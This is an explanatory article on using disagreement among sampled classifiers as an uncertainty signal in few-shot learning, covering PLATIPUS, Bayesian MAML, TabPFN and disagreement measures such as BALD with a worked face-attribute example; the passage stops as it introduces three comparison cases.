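# Agreement among sampled hypotheses as an uncertainty signal for small-data classifiers

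## Why a few labelled examples can fit several different classifiers

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A program finds the rule by fitting it to examples that people have already labelled. With many thousands of examples, the rules that fit them usually give new inputs the same labels. With only five or ten, several rules can fit the examples perfectly and still give opposite labels to the next input. A program can produce many plausible rules from the same few examples and compare their predictions. Another label, or a person's judgement, would help most on inputs where the rules disagree. Agreement offers some reason to trust a prediction, but how much depends on where the rules came from and how the prediction will be used.

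### Ten faces and three rules

Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, built classification tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes. In one task, the learner receives five positive images and five negative ones. Every positive face is young, wears a hat and has its mouth open; the negative faces lack these attributes. The true rule uses only two of the three attributes, but the learner can't tell which two from the ten images. Three rules classify all ten correctly: "young and in a hat", "young with an open mouth", and "in a hat with an open mouth".

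Suppose a new photograph shows a young man in a hat with his mouth shut. He is positive under the rule "young and in a hat" and negative under either of the other rules. The table gives the labels for other kinds of face.

| New face | Young + hat | Young + open mouth | Hat + open mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, hat, mouth shut | positive | negative | negative |
| Young, no hat, mouth open | negative | positive | negative |
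| Older, hat, mouth open | negative | negative | positive |
| All three attributes | positive | positive | positive |
| One attribute or none | negative | negative | negative |

The rules disagree on every face that has exactly two of the three attributes, and on no others. If all eight combinations of attributes were equally common, these would be three-eighths of all faces, and any two of the rules would disagree on a quarter of all faces.

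Later papers by other researchers, including *ST-MAML* (2021), have reused the task as a benchmark. The task is artificial in that somebody has written down the attributes, so the candidate rules are known in advance, whereas ordinary photographs come with no such list. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) describes the same ambiguity arising from backgrounds and other objects that appear alongside the labelled object. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of cars photographed in cities and birds photographed in nature. A classifier can get those labels right by using either the object or the scenery, and the two kinds of classifier can be told apart only on images that break the pattern, such as a bird in a street.

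### The vocabulary, applied to the faces

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs nobody has seen yet. A trained classifier is one hypothesis. A *few-shot problem* is a learning task with only a handful of labelled examples, often one to ten per class.

The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in a chosen class that fit every labelled example. Its size depends heavily on the class. If a rule may combine the three attributes in any way, it must assign a label to each of the eight combinations. The ten images settle two of these (all three attributes means positive, none means negative) and leave six free, so $2^6 = 64$ hypotheses survive, including "wears a hat". If the class contains only rules that require exactly two attributes, three survive. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman,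 2019) illustrates the effect with rectangles drawn around the positive points on a plane. When the rectangles must line up with the axes, every rectangle that fits the data gives the same label to two of the three query points. When tilted rectangles are also allowed, none of the three points has a certain label. The data are the same in both cases, so the unanimity came partly from the assumption about which rectangles were allowed.

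In the face task, a *prior* cuts 64 rules down to three. A prior is the probability that each hypothesis has before the new labels arrive. Finn and colleagues obtained theirs through meta-learning rather than writing it by hand. In meta-learning, a program practises on many earlier tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. They trained on several hundred earlier tasks, each defined by a pair of attributes. A learner trained this way has good reason to expect another pair, but no reason to prefer any particular one.

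The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis after the prior meets the labelled data. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$p(h \mid D) \propto p(h)\, p(D \mid h),$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ the labelled data, and $p(D \mid h)$ the probability of seeing those labels if $h$ were true. All three pair rules predict the ten labels perfectly, so with an even prior each ends up with probability 1/3. Further labels can break the tie. If the young man in the hat with his mouth shut turns out to be positive, two rules fall and one remains. If he is negative, only "young and in a hat" falls, and two remain. (A real neural network holds its prior implicitly, in its parameters, and methods that sample from its posterior only approximate this tidy arithmetic.)

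A label for a face with all three attributes would eliminate nothing. That face lies outside the *disagreement region*, which *Activized Learning* (2011) defines for a set of hypotheses $V$ as

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : \text{some } h_1, h_2 \in V \text{ have } h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)\}.$$

If the version space contains the true rule, the label of every input outside this region is already known, because all the surviving rules, including the true one, assign it the same label. But suppose the five positive people all happened to be wearing earrings too, and the true rule was about earrings. The three pair rules would still agree on most new faces, yet their agreement would not guarantee the correct label, because none of them would be the true rule.

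*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and more labels could reduce it. The doubt over the young man in the hat is of this kind. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even when the right hypothesis is known, because the label itself is noisy or ambiguous. Suppose the rule is known to be "young with an open mouth", and the photograph shows a woman of about forty with her lips slightly parted. Two careful people could disagree about her label, however many other faces had been labelled. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

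The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the set-up. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, a date of birth with each photograph would settle most disagreements about who is young. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner with just two hypotheses left, one certain that the label is positive and the other certain that it is negative. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between hypotheses, but nearly zero if it means the number of hypotheses left, because almost all have been ruled out. The face task is close to this case, since only three of 64 hypotheses remain and they contradict one another on some faces. Agreement-based methods use the disagreement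 definition, which seems sensible when the concern is the label for a particular face. However, the disagreement score can be low even when many untested hypotheses remain, if they agree on that input.

### What a single confidence score leaves out

Most classifiers report a confidence with each label, but that confidence need not drop on the disputed faces. Standard training adjusts one set of parameters until the rule they encode fits the examples, then returns that rule. On the face task, the version of the learner that does no sampling always recovered exactly one of the three rules. If it recovered "young and in a hat", it might report 97% positive for the young man with his mouth shut. That figure reflects how clearly he meets that rule and doesn't take into account the two other rules that training could equally well have produced.

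Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise argue that keeping only the most probable hypothesis from the posterior discards the epistemic uncertainty. They also show that a single network can be confident and wrong, using two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabels as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and "stone wall" at 88%. These mistakes need not come from ambiguous training data.

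Averaging over the hypotheses is an improvement, but it hides the source of the uncertainty. Averaging the three pair rules gives the young man in the hat a 1/3 probability of being positive. A learner that had the right rule would also report 1/3 for a photograph that a third of annotators would call positive. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that someone knows to be fair with a coin about which they know nothing, and the averaged chance of heads is one half for both. The source of the uncertainty may not matter if the classifier has to answer, as Bayesians often argue, but it does matter if the classifier can request a label or decline to answer. The separate predictions are therefore worth keeping alongside their average.

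Checking the rules on held-out data doesn't reliably expose the problem either. If the held-out faces also have either all three attributes or none, each rule scores 100%. Teney and colleagues found something similar in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture. They trained several models and forced them to rely on different features. Three of these models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but used different parts of the images. They argue that the usual practice of optimising one solution hides the existence of the others.

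Small datasets make this problem worse, but large ones do not always solve it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a *Rashomon set* as the models whose error on a dataset is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. A Rashomon set is looser than a version space because its models may make some mistakes on the data. These models can still disagree about individual cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model would refuse and another, equally accurate model would approve.

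### The 2018 proposal

Finn and colleagues' method, PLATIPUS, adds noise to how the network adapts to the new examples, so that repeated runs yield different classifiers. The project page for *Probabilistic Model Agnostic Meta-Learning* shows an example with three attributes in which, for each pair, at least one sampled classifier responds to that pair and ignores the third attribute.

They suggested using agreement among such samples as a measure of uncertainty. The samples could also guide *active learning*, in which the learner chooses the unlabelled examples that a person should label, and help predict whether more data would improve the result. A person could also look at the samples and indicate which one is preferable. In the face task, someone might see how each of the three classifiers sorts a page of photographs and choose the page that looks right, which could be quicker than labelling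 each photograph. They called uncertainty crucial for deciding whether to trust the learned classifier in safety-critical work, such as few-shot medical image classification.

The paper's evidence covers much less than this list. Its classification experiments measured whether the samples captured the different rules, and how accurately. Finn and colleagues tested only one use, choosing data, and only on a toy regression problem of fitting curves through points along a single axis. They ran no experiments on medical images, or on whether agreement tells a trustworthy classifier from an untrustworthy one. In the NIPS reviews of *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018), one referee listed as the "primary weakness" that the submission never used its uncertainty for anything. The same referee asked whether the reported coverage of the rules and the accuracy were good enough, and answered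 that it depends on what someone does with the output. New experiments in the authors' response met several of the referee's concerns, but whether the results are good enough for their intended use still seems the right question to ask of every method of this kind.

### Three decisions that need different evidence

The uses on the 2018 list involve decisions with different stakes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. They are easy to confuse because they all rely on the same samples.

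Choosing which label to request is the most forgiving use of the disagreement score, because the learner's ranking of the unlabelled inputs need only be better than picking at random. In the face task, any face with exactly two of the attributes will eliminate at least one rule, and a face with all three will eliminate none. If the learner requests a label for an unhelpful face, it wastes only that label. Asking a person to pick between sampled classifiers also takes a little human effort and provides information about which rule is right.

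Releasing a single prediction is riskier, since a mistake reaches whoever relies on it. The classifier can instead *abstain*, which means declining to predict on that input and passing it to a person or another process. For the young man in the hat, the best guess is "negative", which has a one-in-three chance of being wrong under the posterior. If all errors are equally harmful, abstaining is better whenever it does less than a third of the harm of an error. For a face with all three attributes, the calculated risk is zero. Here the score must be accurate in absolute terms, not just rank inputs correctly. If the true rule is missing from the samples, the classifier will release wrong answers on which every sampled hypothesis agrees.

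Deciding whether to release a classifier requires judging its error rate over all the inputs it will meet, which depends on what those inputs are. Suppose someone picks "young and in a hat" and puts it to use. If the three rules are equally probable and the eight combinations of attributes are equally common, its expected error rate is one in six. If the classifier is used only on photographs of people in hats, with the other attributes still evenly mixed, the expected rate rises to one in four, even though the posterior over the rules is the same. Releasing a classifier also means comparing one few-shot problem with another, because some datasets determine the rule and others leave several possible. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their method's estimate of the variation among hypotheses is crude and might gauge uncertainty less well when tasks differ in how ambiguous they are. A hospital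 with several small imaging datasets would have tasks that differ in this way.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives a more general argument for keeping the decisions apart. It defines uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after choosing the best available action, given the decision they have to make and the loss attached to each outcome. Under squared error, this is the variance, and under the logarithmic loss common in classification, it is entropy, so two people with the same beliefs but different losses can need different measures. The paper also finds that a popular score for selecting data can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run, though it is still useful for choosing what to label next.

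## How several plausible classifiers are sampled from one small dataset

In the face task, three rules fit the ten images and each has posterior probability 1/3, so ideal sampling only requires rolling a die to pick one. Repeated rolls produce each rule in proportion to its probability, so the share of sampled rules that label a face positive estimates the chance that it is positive. A rule that the prior excluded, such as the one about earrings, is never sampled. Practical methods for neural networks all fall short of this ideal in different ways.

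### Exact draws from the posterior

For a neural network, a hypothesis is one setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta$ stands for a setting, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, because it is the prior multiplied by the probabilities the network gives to the correct labels of the ten images. The denominator is the integral of that product over every possible setting of thousands or millions of weights, and it generally has no formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by moving step by step between settings and comparing only their relative probabilities. In a large network, though, it can take a very long time to move from one high-probability region to another, and it has to start again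 for each new dataset. Finn and colleagues call exact inference in such networks impractical.

A common shortcut is to replace the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, around one good setting of the weights. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) argues that a few examples leave too much uncertainty for a Gaussian to be a good approximation. In the face task, for example, the three rules may sit in separate regions of weight space. A narrow Gaussian over one region would then miss the other two, and a wide one would often sample weights that encode no valid rule.

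Exact inference is possible for some simpler models, such as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process puts its prior directly on functions and updates it with matrix algebra, which takes little compute when examples are few. Myers and Sardana (2020) use this for few-shot curve fitting in *Bayesian Meta-Learning Through Variational Gaussian Processes*. They also note that the standard version makes roughly Gaussian predictions, which suit smooth curves much better than functions that jump.

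### PLATIPUS: noise before adaptation

Finn and colleagues built PLATIPUS on an earlier method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which learns a good starting point for training. MAML practises on many earlier tasks, each split into a few training examples $D$ and some held-out examples $D'$. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ that work well on $D'$ after one or a few gradient steps on $D$, where a gradient step is a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With one step of size $\alpha$, it minimises

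$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} L\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta, D),\, D'\big),$$

where $L$ is the error. Nothing in this procedure is random once the starting point is fixed, so ten images always lead to the same classifier.

PLATIPUS learns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each starting weight, instead of a single value. Given a new task, it samples a classifier as follows:

1. Start at the mean weights and take a gradient step on the labelled examples.
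2. Add random noise to every weight, using the learned variances. The result is a noisy starting point $\theta$.
3. Take further gradient steps from $\theta$ on the same examples. The final weights $\phi$ are one sampled classifier.
4. For another sample, go back to step 2 and draw fresh noise.

In symbols, with a learned step size $\gamma_p$ and one gradient step at each stage,

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu - \gamma_p \nabla L(\mu, D),\, \sigma^2\big), \qquad \phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta, D).$$

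The noise is added before the later gradient steps, so those steps can turn different starting points into different working classifiers. Noise added to a finished classifier might only damage it.

The difficult part is learning how much noise to add, and where. During practice, PLATIPUS draws its starting point from a second distribution, $q$, whose mean comes from a gradient step on the held-out examples $D'$. In an ambiguous task, those examples reveal which rule is right. The distribution used on new tasks, $p$, depends only on $D$. Training minimises

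$$L(\phi, D') + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta \mid D') \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

The first term rewards classifiers that predict the held-out labels. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and becomes large when $q$ often draws starting points that are very unlikely under $p$. When many tasks have similar training examples but different correct rules, $p$ can keep the penalty low by spreading over starting points that lead to all of those rules. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength, and Finn and colleagues found that larger values gave more varied samples but modestly reduced accuracy.

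### How many of the three rules it finds

To test this, they used face attributes that had not appeared in training. For each ambiguous set of ten images, they sampled 15 classifiers and assigned each one to whichever of the three valid rules best matched its predictions on test images. Hypothesis coverage is the number of rules with at least one classifier assigned to them, averaged over 100 test tasks. They measured each classifier's accuracy against its assigned rule.

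| Method | Valid rules found, of 3 | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% ± 1.8 | 0.73 |
| MAML with added noise | 1.89 ± 0.04 | 84.3% ± 1.6 | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, $\beta = 0.05$ | 1.59 ± 0.03 | 88.3% ± 1.1 | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, $\beta = 0.15$ | 1.94 ± 0.04 | 87.8% ± 1.0 | 0.56 |

Sampling with plain noise finds nearly as many rules as PLATIPUS, 1.89 compared with 1.94. PLATIPUS's learned procedure mainly makes the classifiers more accurate. They are 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those from plain noise and nearly as accurate as MAML's single classifier.

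Even the best version misses about one valid rule in three. Too few draws can't be the main reason, because 15 exact draws from a posterior split evenly among three rules would miss a particular rule with probability $(2/3)^{15}$, or about 0.2%, and would find 2.99 rules on average. The count may also overstate how many rules were found, because each classifier counts towards its closest rule even if the match is poor.

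If the samples include "young and in a hat" and "young with an open mouth" but not "in a hat with an open mouth", they will agree that an older person in a hat with an open mouth is negative, even though that face has a one-in-three chance of being positive under the true posterior. The missing rule hides this uncertainty. Disagreement among the samples can also overstate uncertainty. The sampled classifiers mislabel about one image in eight even by their own assigned rule, so some of their disagreement comes from these errors rather than from ambiguity in the ten images.

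Finn and colleagues acknowledge that PLATIPUS gives a crude estimate of the variation among hypotheses. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* that PLATIPUS adapts the mean to a new task but leaves the variance unchanged. It therefore adds the same amount of noise whether the ten images determine the rule or leave three possible. The later gradient steps may pull the samples back together when the data are decisive, but nothing guarantees that they will do so by the right amount. Finn and colleagues suggest letting the variance depend on the labelled examples. Nguyen and colleagues' method, VAMPIRE, does this by adapting both the mean and the variance, but it draws all its weights from one Gaussian, so it could still miss rules far from the centre.

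### Bayesian MAML: particles that push one another apart

Kim and colleagues' alternative keeps several complete sets of weights, called particles, and updates them together. With $M$ particles and step size $\epsilon$, particle $\theta_i$ moves according to

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\epsilon}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big[ k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(\theta_j \mid D) + \nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j, \theta_i) \Big].$$

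The kernel $k$ measures how close two particles are. The first term inside the brackets moves each particle towards weights with higher posterior probability, using the gradients of all the particles but giving more influence to nearby ones. The second term pushes particles away from their neighbours, which stops them all from converging on the best-fitting solution. With only one particle, the second term is zero and the procedure reduces to MAML.

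Meta-learning chooses the particles' starting positions jointly, so that a few updates on a new task spread them well. Kim and colleagues worried that choosing these positions only for accuracy on held-out labels could overfit those labels and lose the uncertainty, so they train with a "Chaser loss". For each practice task, the particles take a few steps using the training examples to produce the "chaser", then further steps using the training and held-out examples together to produce the "leader". The loss is the squared distance between each chaser particle and its leader. Because the leader moves towards a posterior and not just towards the lowest error, the loss favours particles that stay spread out.

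This method can't find more rules than it has particles. Each extra particle is another copy of the model to store and update, although Kim and colleagues describe a way to share some of the weights. The repulsion also acts on the distance between weights, and particles with very different weights don't always follow different rules. Reordering a network's internal units changes its weights but not its predictions, so two particles can be far apart and still give every face the same label.

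### Training again from a different random seed

The simplest method is to train the same kind of network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Each trained network is one sampled hypothesis. Myers and Sardana describe the meta-learning version, in which several separately trained MAML models each adapt to the new task. They treat the models' outputs as samples from a "posterior distribution", a term they put in quotation marks. How often training produces a given hypothesis depends on the training procedure and is not guaranteed to match that hypothesis's posterior probability.

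Nothing pushes the members to differ, either. They may all settle on hats and youth because those attributes are the easiest to learn from pixels. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* that hypotheses tend to cluster near the best fit even when researchers deliberately train ensembles to reach less likely but still plausible ones.

Another option is to vary the data with the *bootstrap*, which draws new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, and trains a classifier on each. This shows how much a classifier depends on particular examples, but it would do little for the face task. The three attributes always vary together in the ten images, so any resample that contains both classes fits the same three rules. Any differences among the classifiers would have to come from accidental details of the images or from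 the training procedure.

### TabPFN: one prediction and no separate hypotheses

Many people now use a *tabular foundation model* for small tables of data, such as patient records or laboratory measurements. Developers train the model once on a very large number of datasets, and users then apply it to their own data without further training. TabPFN is the best-known example. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) lists versions 3 and 3.5 as the latest releases of TabPFN.

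TabPFN is a *prior-data fitted network*. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, explain how such a network learns. A simulator draws a random data-generating rule from a prior, uses it to produce a labelled dataset, and hides some of the labels. The network takes in the remaining labelled examples together with the features of a hidden one, and predicts the missing label. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Over many simulated datasets, the best possible strategy is to output the *posterior predictive distribution*,

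$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D)\, dh,$$

which averages the predictions of all hypotheses $h$, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The prior is therefore the simulator, and the network approximates the result of Bayesian inference in one pass.

Such an average doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. For the young man in the hat, an ideal network would output only the 1/3. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose every bias is equally likely beforehand. The ideal predicted probability of heads on the next toss is exactly one half both after 5 heads in 10 tosses and after 500 heads in 1,000, but the standard deviation of the posterior for the coin's bias is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

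Training several such networks from different seeds wouldn't solve this either. If each had learned its task perfectly, all of them would output 1/3 for the young man, and their agreement would show only that they had computed the same average. Fortini and colleagues similarly object that ensembles measure uncertainty about the trained network, not about the rule behind the user's data.

### What the 2026 tests found

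The averaged probabilities are often good. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to numerical summaries that separate pretrained networks had produced from images and other inputs. Across 22,820 test episodes, TabPFN had the best average rank for calibration, while logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, ranked slightly ahead on accuracy. The paper's representative setting has 100 examples per class, which is much more data than the face task has.

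*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compared three foundation models with FLIC, a form of logistic regression adapted for small samples, on simulated patients whose true risks were known. It measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme. In the main scenarios, one patient in ten had the outcome. With 200 patients, median slopes were 0.72 to 0.75 for FLIC and 0.83 to 0.85 for the foundation model TabICLv2, so both were overconfident. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with medians between 1.02 and 1.19. Its advantage over FLIC was still too uncertain to establish in three of the eight main scenarios, and the two were equivalent by the study's criterion in the other five.

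Results are more mixed for predicting numbers than for predicting labels. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes and found that the Gaussian processes often gave better uncertainty estimates when data were scarce. They scored each 95% interval by its width plus a penalty for missing the true value, so lower is better. On the Griewank test function, with ten inputs, 100 examples and little noise, the Gaussian process scored 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46. On a buckling problem with only 40 examples and the same noise level, TabPFN did better, scoring 0.66 against 1.57. The comparison depends heavily on which method's prior suits the function.

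Even when a model predicts well on average, a single prediction can depend heavily on which examples the model was given. Shi and colleagues drew 20 datasets of 100 protein mutations each from a collection of 8,754, and asked TabPFN 2.6 how one mutation would affect the protein's stability. The estimate was negative for 14 datasets and positive for six, while a model fitted to the whole collection gave a small negative value. The researchers also found that estimates from small datasets can be too high or too low on average, and measuring the variation between datasets would not detect this bias.

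### Getting the hypotheses back out

A network that outputs only averages can still yield separate hypotheses if we feed its own predictions back into it. For the young man in the hat, we pick a label at random, with a 1/3 chance of "positive", and add the photograph to the dataset with that label. If the label is positive, only the rule "young and in a hat" still fits, and all later predictions will follow it. If the label is negative, two rules remain, and a young person with no hat and an open mouth now has a 1/2 chance of being positive. We pick that label at random too, and continue until all eight combinations of attributes have labels, which together define one complete rule. Starting again from the original ten images may give a different rule, and over many repetitions each of the three rules appears a third of the time.

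Statisticians call the resulting distribution a *martingale posterior*. The name comes from a consistency condition that allows an invented label to change a later prediction but requires the average change to be zero. For example, the young person with no hat starts with a 1/3 chance of being positive. After the first invented label, that chance becomes 0 with probability 1/3 or 1/2 with probability 2/3, so the average is still 1/3.

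Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, apply the procedure to TabPFN. They add invented examples, typically 500, to a dataset, fit a simple model such as logistic regression to the result, and repeat. For a classification problem, each fitted model is a sampled classifier. To check the spread of the samples, they measured how often a 95% region contained the coefficients that the same simple model would have if fitted to the whole population. It contained them in 87% to 100% of trials on ten real classification problems, but in only 78% to 91% on four synthetic ones with 100 examples each. They warn that the regions can be too small when a classification problem has few examples for the number of coefficients, as in few-shot learning.

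The face task shows another weakness in Ng and colleagues' procedure, which invents labels but takes the features of each new example from the existing data. Applied to the ten faces, it would never generate a face with exactly two of the attributes, so the invented examples could never favour one rule over another. Drawing the features from a pool of unlabelled photographs would fix this if the pool contained such faces.

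TabPFN also breaks the consistency condition, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ng and colleagues argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, noting that their samples usually stabilized as the invented data grew. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) uses TabPFN only for the first prediction, then switches to a mathematical update that satisfies the condition exactly. In tests on eight regression datasets, its 90% intervals contained a reference value 79% to 99% of the time, against 57% to 90% for the bootstrap. But the method treats each input separately, so while it can show how uncertain the prediction is for one face, it can't produce a rule that labels all the faces consistently.

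Fortini and colleagues avoid inventing data altogether. They give TabPFN the real examples one at a time and record how much each changes the prediction for a chosen input. If $\Delta_k$ is the change after example $k$, the epistemic variance after $n$ examples is, in the simplest case, approximately

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2.$$

Predictions that keep changing sharply late in the sequence imply a large variance. The method also estimates how the uncertainties at several inputs are correlated. However, its guarantee is for large $n$, and it assumes that the posterior is roughly Gaussian. The examples use 200 coin tosses and 753 survey respondents. With ten faces, each valid rule gives the young man a probability of either 0 or 1, so a bell curve centred on 1/3 describes these probabilities poorly.

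Hofman and colleagues also start from a single trained model. They raise or lower its score for one class by the same amount on every input, for as long as the model still fits the training labels almost as well as before. This produces a range of plausible probabilities with very little compute. But the shift makes a class more likely on every input or less likely on every input, so it can't reproduce two rules where the first gives a class a higher probability than the second does on one face and a lower probability on another.

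A more direct approach is to train the network to output hypotheses. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) did this for standard statistical models, including the family that contains logistic regression, and obtained samples similar in quality to those from MCMC. The user has to choose the family of models in advance, and no sample can fall outside it.

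### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model can also classify from a few examples placed in its prompt, but asking it the same question 20 times does not sample 20 hypotheses. Repeated answers about one face give, at best, an estimate of the averaged prediction, as a single TabPFN output does. The answers don't combine into rules either, because nothing links the seventh answer about one face to the seventh answer about another. The invented-label procedure would link them by keeping earlier answers in the prompt, but it works reliably only if the model updates its predictions consistently.

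Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of the martingale condition in large language models. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Ng and colleagues argue that language models suit the procedure less well than TabPFN does because their predictions depend on the order of the examples and because they are trained to predict text rather than to approximate a posterior.

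*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) says pretrained language models still often fail at tasks that require reasoning under uncertainty. Special fine-tuning can make a model's choices match those of a Bayesian decision-maker, but the paper cautions that their beliefs need not match, since many different beliefs lead to the same choice. This is a serious gap for a method that depends on the spread of beliefs. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by using extra queries to put a lower bound on the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty, which gives a number for each prediction but no hypotheses.

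Asking for rules instead of labels looks more promising. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) calls a language model several times, at different levels of randomness, and has it write a complete hypothesis in words each time. It then weights the hypotheses by how well they explain the data and averages their predictions. For the faces, one call might return "young and wearing a hat", a rule that a person can read and a program can apply to every photograph. The weighting partly corrects for a model that writes bad rules too often. However, it can't distinguish between the three valid rules, because they explain the ten labels equally well, and it can't add a valid rule that no call produced.

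## How agreement is measured, and how many samples it takes

Suppose a method has sampled $M$ hypotheses, and each gives a new photograph a probability of being positive. Let $p_m$ be the probability from hypothesis $m$, $\bar p$ the average of all $M$ probabilities, and $v$ the share of hypotheses that vote "positive" because their probability is above one half. A score can summarize these numbers using only the votes, only the average, or the spread of the probabilities, so two scores can rank the same pair of photographs in opposite orders.

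### Counting votes

The simplest score is *pairwise disagreement*, the share of pairs of hypotheses that give the input different labels. With two classes it equals

$$\frac{2M}{M-1}\, v(1-v).$$

If three of ten hypotheses vote "positive", 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%.

The *disagreement rate* keeps one pair of hypotheses fixed and varies the input. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Easily Flip-Flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning*, define it as

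$$\rho(h_1, h_2) = P\big[h_1(X) \neq h_2(X)\big],$$

where $X$ is a randomly drawn input, and estimate it by counting how often the two labels differ on a finite set of inputs. The count needs no correct labels, only inputs like those the classifier will meet. If two rules disagree on a quarter of all faces, 100 unlabelled photographs give an estimate with a standard error of about four percentage points.

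*Vote entropy* extends vote counting to any number of classes. If $v_y$ is the share of hypotheses that vote for class $y$, it equals

$$-\sum_y v_y \log_2 v_y.$$

Vote entropy is zero when the vote is unanimous and, with two classes, peaks at 1 bit when the vote splits evenly. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, trace its use for choosing which examples to label to Engelson and Dagan in 1996. They also list the *variation ratio*, the share of votes that did not go to the winning class. These scores treat a hypothesis that gives "positive" a probability of 51% the same as one that gives it 99%.

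### Using the probabilities

The *variance across samples* measures how far the probabilities lie from their average:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

*Predictive entropy* looks only at the average. For two classes, entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at 90%, and zero at certainty. Predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual hypotheses gives the *mutual information* between the label and the hypothesis:

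$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) named this score BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It is high when the average prediction is uncertain but the individual hypotheses are confident, which can only happen if the hypotheses disagree.

The BALD formula came from asking how much an input's label will teach us about which hypothesis is right. We can calculate this directly as the entropy of the current posterior minus its expected entropy after we see the label. In the face task, three equally probable rules have an entropy of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The label of the young man in the hat leaves either one rule (zero bits) or, with probability 2/3, two rules (1 bit). The expected entropy afterwards is 0.67 bits, so his label provides 0.92 bits of information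 on average. The BALD formula gives the same answer, because the rules' averaged prediction has entropy $H(1/3) = 0.92$ and each rule's own prediction has zero entropy.

The two calculations always give the same result because mutual information is symmetric, but the direct one takes far more computation. It requires a new posterior for every candidate input and every label that input might have, and the entropy of a posterior over a network's weights is very hard to compute. BALD requires only one posterior and some arithmetic on predicted probabilities.

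### Three cases

The measures differ on three simple inputs. In case (a), every hypothesis gives the input a probability of 0.5. In case (b), half the hypotheses give it 0 and half give it 1. In case (c), half give it 0.9 and half give it 0.6.

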